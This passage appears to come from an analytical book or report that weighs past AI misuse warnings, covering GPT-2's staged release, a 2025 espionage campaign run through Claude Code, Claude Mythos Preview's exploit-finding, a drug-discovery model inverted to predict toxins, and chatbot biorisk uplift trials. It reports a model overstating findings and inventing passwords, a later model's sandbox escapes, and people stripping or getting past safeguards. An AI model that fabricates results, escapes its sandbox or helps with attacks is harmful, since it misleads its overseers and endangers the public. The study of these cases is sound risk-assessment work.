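Misuse and other safety worries appear more often as reasons for withholding whole models. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 after announcing its hacking abilities. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report from that November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen sources. Some of the debate was about whether to train such models at all.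 These are employees' opinions, not a publication policy, but they suggest that the concern about release is sincere.

Nobody knows how many papers researchers have withheld for fear of misuse, because researchers seldom explain publicly why they didn't publish. Withholding a paper doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. The Berkeley computer scientist Emma Pierson, discussing the unicorn study, pointed out that secret research can speed up the development of dangerous models just as open research can.

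Commercial secrecy can also prevent researchers from warning the public. In November 2026, The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* described Google DeepMind researchers who wanted to speak publicly about dangers but had signed non-disclosure agreements.

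## Did warnings about fake text and hacking prove right?

Readers can compare a published warning with what happened later. In February 2019, OpenAI warned that people might use its text generator GPT-2 to produce fake news and spam. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign. In April 2026, the company kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

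If a warning gets people to prepare and nothing bad happens, the outcome looks just like a false alarm, so checking whether the harm arrived isn't enough to judge the warning. A warning can also be right about the danger but give outsiders no way of knowing that at the time.

### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) showed samples of the model's writing and acknowledged that it usually took a few tries to get a good one. On familiar topics such as Brexit, the model produced reasonable text about half the time. It sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, its training data and the training code, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the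 technology".

OpenAI worded its warning fairly mildly, saying it could "imagine" people using such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. Its evidence showed only that misuse was plausible. The post presented fluent samples and described a version of the model that could write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating, but it reported no test of whether the text fooled anyone or saved spammers money.

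People remember OpenAI as saying it knew GPT-2 was dangerous, when it had said it was concerned and not sure. Its post doesn't contain the words "too dangerous to release", but seven years later The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) still put them in quotation marks and attributed them to OpenAI. OpenAI was partly responsible for this, because it also wrote, without hedging, that the public would "need to become more skeptical of text they find online", and because refusing to release a model alarms people more than any statement about it.

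### The objections and the defence

Critics could point out that OpenAI had listed four misuses without saying how likely they were. Propagandists already hired people to write, but OpenAI didn't compare the model with that practice. Outsiders couldn't use the full model to make the comparison themselves.

The secrecy also kept university groups with little money from checking the results by training the same model on the same data, while a rich company or a government could build its own. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said that staged release wasn't very useful for GPT-2 because the work was "very easily replicable", though it might set a precedent. According to The Decoder, others in the field dismissed the whole thing as a publicity stunt. OpenAI's post did mention that the company was hiring, but many posts from AI labs do the same.

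The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Sceptics had compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which people had lived with for years. The essay replied that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. It argued that the field could progress sustainably only if researchers considered misuse before release. OpenAI had likewise written that researchers would eventually need norms for publication. This defence hardly depends on GPT-2 being dangerous, so it isn't refuted by the fact that the model turned out to be harmless. But for the same reason, it can't justify telling the public to worry about GPT-2 in particular.

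### Nine months of staged release

The version OpenAI released in February 2019 was only 8% of the size of the full model, MIT Technology Review noted. In May, OpenAI switched to staged release, publishing a version with 355 million parameters, or weights, that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

Meanwhile, OpenAI gave the full model to outside researchers and did some of the work that critics had found missing. In its August update, OpenAI cited a study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the better samples for the study, as a propagandist would, so the result applies to a writer working with the model rather than to the model alone.

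OpenAI also found that detecting the text was difficult. Automatic detectors were right a little over 90% of the time, and the company thought a useful one would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. To see why, suppose a website checks 1,000 articles, 10 of them written by a machine, with a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would catch nine or ten of the machine-written articles but also flag about 50 written by people, so roughly five of every six flags would be wrong. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time would wrongly flag about one article.

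According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI's follow-up report found no actual misuse. That was reassuring, but only the two smallest versions of the model had been public for long, so the finding was weak evidence of what strangers would do with the full model.

By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. None had yet released a full-sized model, and a couple of teams had explicitly chosen staged release for their own systems, so OpenAI's example influenced other researchers for a while. But late that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University published a full-sized copy. By November, keeping the original secret could protect very little, and the expected wave of fake text hadn't come.

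### What happened to machine-written disinformation

Propagandists did start using language models, but only some years later and with better models. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models for tasks such as writing comments and translating articles. It said none of them appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience from using the models. OpenAI was judging the misuse of its own product, so it had some interest in finding little harm.

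*Generative propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack and colleagues, provides independent evidence. It compared articles that a propaganda website with links to Russia published before and after it began using OpenAI's tools. The site published more and covered a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. The propagandists got more text for their effort, which is close to what OpenAI had imagined in 2019. The study can't show whether the extra articles changed anybody's vote.

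The ease of generating text seems to have mattered less than people feared because propagandists still had to find an audience and keep their fake accounts running. Kapoor and colleagues had found that the disinformation study they assessed did not account for these difficulties.

Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls the 2019 concern "overblown". That is a fair description of the claims about GPT-2 itself and of the headlines, but less so of OpenAI's post. OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse and wrong mainly in suggesting that GPT-2 was a good model to start withholding. It also admitted most of the weaknesses in its case.

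Its lasting effect on practice was modest. According to The Decoder, the industry soon settled on testing models, adding safeguards and then releasing them. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, over the internet while keeping the weights private, so it could cut off people who misused the model, which it had never been able to do with GPT-2.

### The espionage report of November 2025

OpenAI had warned about misuse nobody had seen, whereas Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described misuse the company had found in its own records. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state using its programming tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers had got into a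 handful of them.

The most quoted claim in Anthropic's report was that AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter post the same day, Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. It believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

Claude's share depends on what counts as the work, and a reader who sees only "80 to 90%" can't tell what was counted. Jacob Klein, who leads the Anthropic team that found the hackers, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the software that directed Claude, and he called this the hardest part of the entire system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that building the software took them 400 hours and a campaign then took another 100 hours of work, of which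 Claude did 85. Claude would have done 85% of the campaign but only 17% of the whole project. If the hackers reused the software for ten such campaigns, Claude's share of the whole would rise to about 61%.

Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, but said the operation was not fully automatic. The estimate is more useful than the percentage to a company wondering how many attacks to expect, because it suggests how much a small group of hackers could do.

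### What security researchers said was missing

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the traces attackers leave behind, such as the addresses of the computers they used. Other organisations need these to search their own systems for the same intruders. Beaumont added that the methods were standard and that existing tools could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with companies and research labs. That probably helped those defenders, but everyone else had to rely on the company's account.

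Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but asked which tasks AI had really sped up and which the hackers could have done with ordinary tools. She also asked how often people had to step in and how reliable Claude's work was. Her first question is about marginal risk, and an author can usually say something about that without helping a criminal.

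Others were blunter. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the report "a marketing stunt". In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, doubted that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could.

The academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* mostly accepted that an attack like this had happened but questioned how independently the AI had worked. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, described "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions, and thought existing software could have achieved similar savings. Seun Ajao, who teaches data science, found many details believable but thought the story as a whole was probably overstated. Ajao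 still considered even partial automation worrying because it makes it easier to start spying.

Anthropic included some unflattering facts, which need explaining if the report was marketing. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. On the other hand, Anthropic first wrote in its shorter post that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second", then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The error was probably an honest mistake, but readers had no logs to check it against and would have believed it.

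News outlets both overstated and understated the attack's success. CyberScoop wrote that Anthropic claimed the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but that was roughly the number the group had targeted. heise online wrote that the attack had been prevented, although some of the break-ins succeeded.

Later attacks have made the general warning more believable. By April 2026, according to Understanding AI, Bloomberg had reported that a hacker used Claude to steal millions of the Mexican government's records on taxpayers and voters, and Amazon had said that Russian hackers used AI tools to breach more than 600 firewalls. Neither case shows that the 80 to 90% figure was right. Anthropic responded by banning the accounts, telling the affected organisations and improving its detection. Its public report gave other defenders a reason to prepare for such attacks, but little information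 to help detect them.

### The evidence for Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Through this effort, called Project Glasswing, Anthropic wanted defenders to fix their software before anyone else had a model as capable. In its announcement, Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of previously unknown flaws, some of them in "every major operating system and every major web browser".

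*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the technical case. Its lead author, Nicholas Carlini, had gone to OpenAI's dinner in 2019 to argue that caution over GPT-2 was unreasonable. This time the developers had tested the ability they were worried about and compared the model with its predecessor. In a test on the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws into working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

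Understanding AI explains that the Firefox test covered only one of the browser's layers of defence, so none of the 181 exploits could have taken over a user's computer. Most of them also relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. The increase from 2 to 181 is still very large, but it describes only one step of an attack and doesn't mean there are 181 ways to hack Firefox.

Readers had much less evidence about the thousands of other flaws. Over 99% were still unfixed, so Carlini and colleagues couldn't responsibly describe them. Instead, they reported that security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases, and to within one level in 98%.

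Anthropic then estimated that, if the pattern held, it had found more than a thousand further critical flaws. That is a large estimate to base on 198 reports, especially since they weren't a random sample. Anthropic had the model check its own findings first, then sent the contractors the most severe ones, so the 89% doesn't measure how many false alarms there were before that filtering.

The team found a good way to let others check some of its secret evidence later. It published hashes of certain reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing even one letter of the document changes the code. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of telling the software's makers about the flaw. Anyone can then compute the hash again and confirm that the company had that exact document in April. A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw is serious or that the examples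 are typical.

### What the sceptics wanted to see

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who previously worked on safety at OpenAI, noted that Anthropic gave no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools. In remarks reproduced in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she argued that withholding the model helped the company's "safety first" image while preventing experts from validating its claims.

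The false-positive rate matters to attackers as well as defenders. If a model produces 1,000 reports and 900 are real, a beginner can pick one at random and will probably have a real flaw. If only 20 are real, the beginner needs an expert to sort through them, and the claim that the model makes experts unnecessary is false. Many kinds of flaw can't be confirmed automatically, but Carlini and colleagues pointed to one kind that can. When a program mishandles its computer's memory, a standard tool can confirm the error, and all 112 such bugs that the earlier Opus model had found in Firefox turned out to be real.

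In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, David Lie and Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, thought the company was trying to act responsibly and took its decision to hold the model back as "evidence of seriousness". But they compared the published examples to a "highlight reel" because outsiders couldn't see the failures. They added that Aisle, a security company, had reproduced many of the examples with smaller models that anyone could use.

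They also worried about who got access. The 50 organisations mostly make widely used software, which the model probably handles best because of its training. Hospital equipment and regional banks' systems would have to wait. An attacker who already understood such systems could combine that knowledge with a model like Mythos before any defender with the same expertise had the chance. Schneier and Lie wanted Anthropic to publish overall performance figures, which would not reveal particular flaws, and to give academics and specialists access.

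Anthropic may have had other motives for holding the model back. Understanding AI noted that Mythos Preview cost five times as much to use as Opus 4.6 and that Anthropic was already short of computing power. Keeping the model from rivals could also help the company.

### A test by someone else

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete the 32-step simulated attack that Anterola and colleagues discuss, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

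The institute said plainly that its simulated network had no staff defending it and that the model faced no consequences for setting off an alarm. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model could break into well-defended ones. This is a good example of measured framing of a worrying result, because someone running a small company's network could see from it that they should install their updates, and a large bank could see that the risk to its own network was still unknown.

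A month later, the institute tested a newer version of the model. The newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which the first version had failed, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

Going from an average of 16 steps to 22 is a much smaller improvement than going from 2 exploits to 181. Both results can be right because they measure different abilities. Newspaper readers mostly saw the more dramatic result. Thomas Friedman interrupted his writing on the Iran war to devote a *New York Times* column to the model. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* criticised the column as alarming.

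### What people had fixed by November 2026

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed it from the start to see whether the claims were justified. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the totals as of 2 November, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the public entries.

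| Findings on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings, including those not yet public | 37,966 |
| Listed publicly | 7,349 |
| – duplicates | 1,654 |
| – withdrawn | 419 |
| – waiting for Anthropic to report them | 193 |
| – reported to the software's maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| – marked fixed | 217 |

The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all findings, and Garrity calls the result "a staggering failure". They are about 4% of the 5,276 public findings left after removing duplicates and withdrawals. Neither percentage measures how often the model was right. No one had yet checked most of the findings in the larger total. In October Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates because it lacked the people to do more.

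The ledger also misses some fixes. Garrity's own search found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number marked fixed. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. Many were presumably in the partners' own private code, where outsiders can't see the repairs. A duplicate may also count in the model's favour, since it can mean that somebody else had already found and fixed the same flaw.

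The hardest evidence for Anthropic to explain comes from curl, a data transfer program that many other programs rely on. According to Zaruko's *Mythos* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos reported five security flaws in curl as confirmed in the spring, and the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. By November Anthropic had sent 45 reports, and Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had looked at 34. He rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and hadn't decided on nine. About three quarters of the 25 decided cases were false alarms, whereas Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are real.

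The two rates come from different samples. Curl is unusually well tested, so it has fewer real flaws left to find, and a larger share of any tool's reports about it will be wrong. The reports may also have had less human checking than those behind Anthropic's figure. Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos reveals about the future of cybersecurity* reports that Cloudflare, one of the companies with access, had better results, finding about 2,000 bugs with fewer false alarms than human testers produce. In April, Khlaaf and Schneier had asked Anthropic to publish this kind of variation.

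### Misuse, and how long the head start lasted

Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and takes this as evidence against "the danger narrative". But the software's makers heard about these flaws before the public did, which is supposed to keep attackers from using them. The low number could mean that the project worked or that the flaws were never much use to criminals. It would help to compare it with the number for similar flaws that people found by other means. The count also leaves out any flaws that criminals found using AI and Anthropic never reported.

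Anthropic's claim that the model was far better than earlier ones at attacking software has held up fairly well. The British tests support it, and people outside the company had noticed a wider change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-written security reports had suddenly stopped being obvious rubbish. The claim about thousands of severe flaws is only partly confirmed. The public can check far more of it than in April, but must still rely on Anthropic and its contractors to judge how severe most of the findings are.

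It is less clear how much the delay achieved, because competitors were close behind. OpenAI announced its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, within days. By May its GPT-5.5 was publicly available, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* argues that it performed about as well as Mythos on most hacking benchmarks. The post adds that those benchmarks don't test the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws, which was Anthropic's main reason for concern. So the head start lasted roughly a month on most benchmarks, but how long it lasted for that more important ability is unknown. With GPT-2, the Brown researchers published their full-sized copy about six months after OpenAI's warning, and OpenAI released the original less than three months later.

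A month is very little time for repairs. David Lindner, a security chief with 25 years in the field, told Fortune (2026) that finding flaws had never been the problem: "We actually have a pile of them that we just don't fix". In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos could turn a newly announced flaw into a working exploit in hours, which used to take weeks (Axios, *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, 2026). This makes unfixed flaws more dangerous, because people have less time to install updates.

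Anthropic's warning brought defenders help, including $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how the company widened access again in August, and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) covers an even better successor in November. But the number of reports grew much faster than the number of people available to deal with them. Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything when, in October, it introduced a scanner that lets open-source maintainers request and sort reports themselves. Between early September and early November, the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

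## Did warnings about chemical and biological misuse prove right?

People attack software every day, so outsiders could start checking Anthropic's claims about Mythos within months. Chemical and biological attacks are too rare to test warnings this way, so anyone who warns that AI will make them easier has to rely on experiments. These experiments have improved a lot since 2022, when a small company published what its software had produced overnight. By 2025, researchers were following 153 beginners through eight weeks in a laboratory.

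### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

In 2020, the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, to speak about how people might misuse drug-discovery software. The company's scientists had never considered this. Their program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and normally penalises any it predicts will be toxic. For the talk, Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, and Sean Ekins, the chief executive, changed the program to reward predicted toxicity instead. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that a 2015 Mac took less than six hours to generate 40,000 molecules. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. Many of the rest were new, and the software predicted that some would be more toxic than VX.

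Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors described this in a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They hoped it would be a wake-up call for their colleagues, "without being overly alarmist". Their field did seem to need one, since Urbina told *Chemistry World* he had never seen a paper on machine learning and toxicity with a section on misuse.

Ekins and his coauthors were careful about what they published. They said they had not made any of the molecules or checked whether anyone could, and they showed some details of the method only to the journal's reviewers. Ekins recalls in a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, that the Swiss laboratory that organized the conference approved the text before submission. The authors had already censored the text themselves, but the editor and reviewers then cut more.

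Most of the commentary is measured, but one sentence overstates the result by saying the experiment showed that a "non-human autonomous creator of a deadly chemical weapon" was entirely feasible. The experiment showed that a program could list candidates. Somebody would still have to work out which of them were poisonous, make one and turn it into a weapon, and the experiment tested none of those steps.

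Other people's summaries made stronger claims. Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) said the software had produced "40,000 toxic molecules". King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a news item from a co-author's university, called them "highly toxic". Lawfare described the misuse as "the creation of novel chemical warfare agents". All three omitted the word "predicted". Urbina had told Chemistry World that some of the molecules would be false positives. Nobody knows how many, because finding out would mean making and testing them. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe thought the company was exactly right to stop where it did.

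### A design is not a weapon

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought it could be premature to regulate drug-design software before anyone had shown that it helped people develop weapons. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins, replied in the same article that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the process.

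The computational scientist Chris von Csefalvay had a different objection, that nobody needs a new nerve agent. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) points out that the existing ones are lethal enough and that a weapon's designer has to consider much besides toxicity, starting with whether anyone can make the substance affordably. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist who writes about ethics, made a similar point in comments to Chemistry World. This is the better objection because it would still apply if all 40,000 predictions were correct. If a shortage of designs isn't what holds poisoners back, more designs add little risk.

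Von Csefalvay also thought the experiment was obvious, because anyone in the field knew that software for avoiding toxicity could look for it instead. Shahar Avin, who studies ways of reducing extreme risks at Cambridge, agreed that it was a natural thing to test, but he was surprised that it had shocked drug designers and took their shock as a sign of how little they thought about misuse. The two views are compatible. If the idea was obvious to anyone with bad intentions, publishing it told them little, but it could still be news to a company that had spent decades trying to cure people.

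The warning got the attention it sought. Ekins lists a White House briefing, a call from the FBI, an invitation from the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban, and enquiries from several companies. Von Csefalvay feared that headlines about poison-spewing AI would lead to rules that hindered honest chemists and stopped nobody else, and he asked for "realism, not alarmism". Ekins isn't sure the attention was worth it either. On his closing slide, he writes that publishing got more people to engage with the problem, then asks, "should it have even happened?"

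### Chatbots and pandemics

A year later, the worry had shifted to chatbots. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour exercise at MIT that Stanford HAI's summary called a cautionary tale. Three groups of three or four people without life-science backgrounds questioned several chatbots about causing a pandemic, then reported what they had learned. Soice and colleagues concluded in their abstract that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified".

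The paper is more cautious in its later sections. Halfway through, it says that chatbots cannot yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, mainly because scientists have publicly identified so few suitable viruses. The methods section, which comes last, calls the work "a qualitative classroom exercise" and says that the researchers kept no detailed records. The students could also search the web on their own devices, so it isn't clear how much of what they learned came from the chatbots.

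Some of the same researchers ran a larger exercise that autumn. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people one to three hours with two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with its normal safeguards and one with extra training to remove them. The participants openly posed as terrorists who wanted the 1918 influenza virus, which the researchers chose because most people now have some immunity to its descendants. The normal model nearly always refused, while the altered one nearly always tried to help.

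No participant obtained all the information needed, though one came close. The altered model's fabrications wasted a lot of participants' time. The researchers found that the model could supply all the important information to someone who recognised its mistakes, but such a person would not be much of a novice.

The exercise supported Bengio's point that people can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards, but it was poor evidence that the model was more useful than a search engine, because all the participants could also use the web. Gopal and colleagues answered that they had never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere. They argued that people ask chatbots for things they could look up because asking is easier, and that people attempt more when a task looks easy. That is plausible, and researchers can test it by giving one group a chatbot and the internet and another group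 only the internet.

### The missing comparison

RAND, an American research organisation, and OpenAI both ran that test and published their results in 2024. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) summarises both studies. RAND had 45 people work in teams to plan a biological attack on paper, and experts scored the plans. The teams with a language model did not score significantly higher than those with only the internet. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 undergraduates, and also found no statistically significant uplift.

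Peppin and colleagues concluded that popular concerns about AI and biological weapons were "not supported by the available scientific evidence". They also complained that nearly all the research was about finding information, which is only an early step in an attack. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study linking better information to success at these later stages.

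Both criticisms were fair in December 2024. But a study of 45 people can easily miss a real effect, and Peppin and colleagues sometimes wrote as if a result that wasn't significant were a result of zero. They also said that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase. One of those was Anthropic's test of Claude 3, which reported "minor uplift" without enough detail for anyone to tell whether it was significant. (The lead author worked at the research arm of Cohere, which sells language models, though many of the others were academics.)

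These results are dated because they cover models from 2023 and early 2024. Neither the RAND nor the OpenAI study involved laboratory work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best test so far of whether chatbots help beginners with practical biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

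The participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. They received training only in safety and how to use a chatbot. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many participants completed the three core tasks. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

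Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The main result is weaker evidence than it seems because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

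The other measures slightly favour AI. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in keeping human cells alive and growing, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also split the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably helped a little, but it could have made people somewhat worse, and it is unlikely to have raised the success rate more than about 2.6-fold. Hong and colleagues describe this as a "modest performance benefit", which fits the estimate of 1.4, but I doubt many biosecurity officials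 would call a 2.6-fold increase modest.

The participants didn't find the chatbots very useful. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from text. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Large gains at a computer

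In the same month another team, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), published what looks like the opposite result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They tested 57 novices on eight sets of hard biology problems that could be done entirely at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and most of them did a single coding or design task under one of those two conditions.

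The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. On a test of practical virology problems, their average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, higher than the 0.22 of expert virologists who had the internet but no AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had plenty of time.

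The abstract says that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", but the range given for that figure belongs to an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a right answer in one group by the odds in the other. Accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, a factor of about 3.4. This is still a large gain, and it came from a proper comparison with the internet, which the 2023 exercises had lacked. However, the novices with AI got more than four fifths of the answers wrong.

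AI did not improve scores on one set of problems, a long virology exercise. The group without AI scored slightly higher, 0.58 against 0.53. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper the exercise was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI is most useful for finding the right material, which nobody needed to do here. That seems likely, but they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is weak evidence.

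The evidence that participants easily got past the models' safeguards is weaker than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. According to the body of the paper, these participants gave no indication of difficulty. Participants who didn't mention the safeguards may have got past them easily, or may never have asked for anything that triggered them.

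The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.49 by itself, while novices using AI scored 0.25. Developers who test only the model may therefore overestimate what a beginner can do with it, at least until beginners learn to trust it more.

### How both results can hold

The two studies used mostly the same generation of models, so a better chatbot doesn't explain the difference. They measured different things.

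| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Task | Handling cells, DNA and a harmless virus | Answering questions, coding and design |
| Main result without AI | 6.6% completed the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |
| Main result with AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks | Just over 17% accuracy |
| Main weakness | Too few successes to detect a moderate effect | Ten people gave most of the written answers |
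| A fair headline | "AI made no clear difference to beginners' success in the lab, but a moderate effect is possible" | "AI helped beginners answer more hard biology questions, though they still got most wrong" |
| An unfair one | "AI can't help people make biological weapons" | "AI turns beginners into virologists" |

A person can learn what to do from a chatbot and still be unable to do it, because laboratory work also takes steady hands and the ability to recognize unhealthy-looking cells. The trial provided some direct evidence of this. People with AI asked for their first batch of materials sooner than people without it, but the two groups chose the right materials about equally often.

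Anterola and colleagues offer a way to put the two kinds of evidence together. They treat an attack as a series of stages that must all succeed, so its overall chance is the chance of each stage multiplied together. Suppose a beginner has a 10% chance of producing a workable plan and, given the plan, a 5% chance of carrying out the laboratory work. The chance of doing both is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. If AI raises the first figure to 40% and leaves the second alone, the chance becomes 2%. If it also multiplies success in the laboratory by 1.4, to 7%, the chance is 2.8%. (These numbers are invented.)

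An optimist can say that more than 97% of beginners would still fail, and that this doesn't count the difficulty of obtaining materials or using what they made, which neither study tested. Pessimists can use the same calculation to say that the risk has risen more than fivefold, and add that even a small chance of a harm as large as a pandemic matters. An honest warning therefore needs to give both the 2.8% and the 0.5% it started from.

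The calculation also assumes that people who can plan only with AI's help are as good in the laboratory as people who could have planned without it. They probably aren't, in which case the 5% should fall as AI brings in less able people, and the increase would be smaller.

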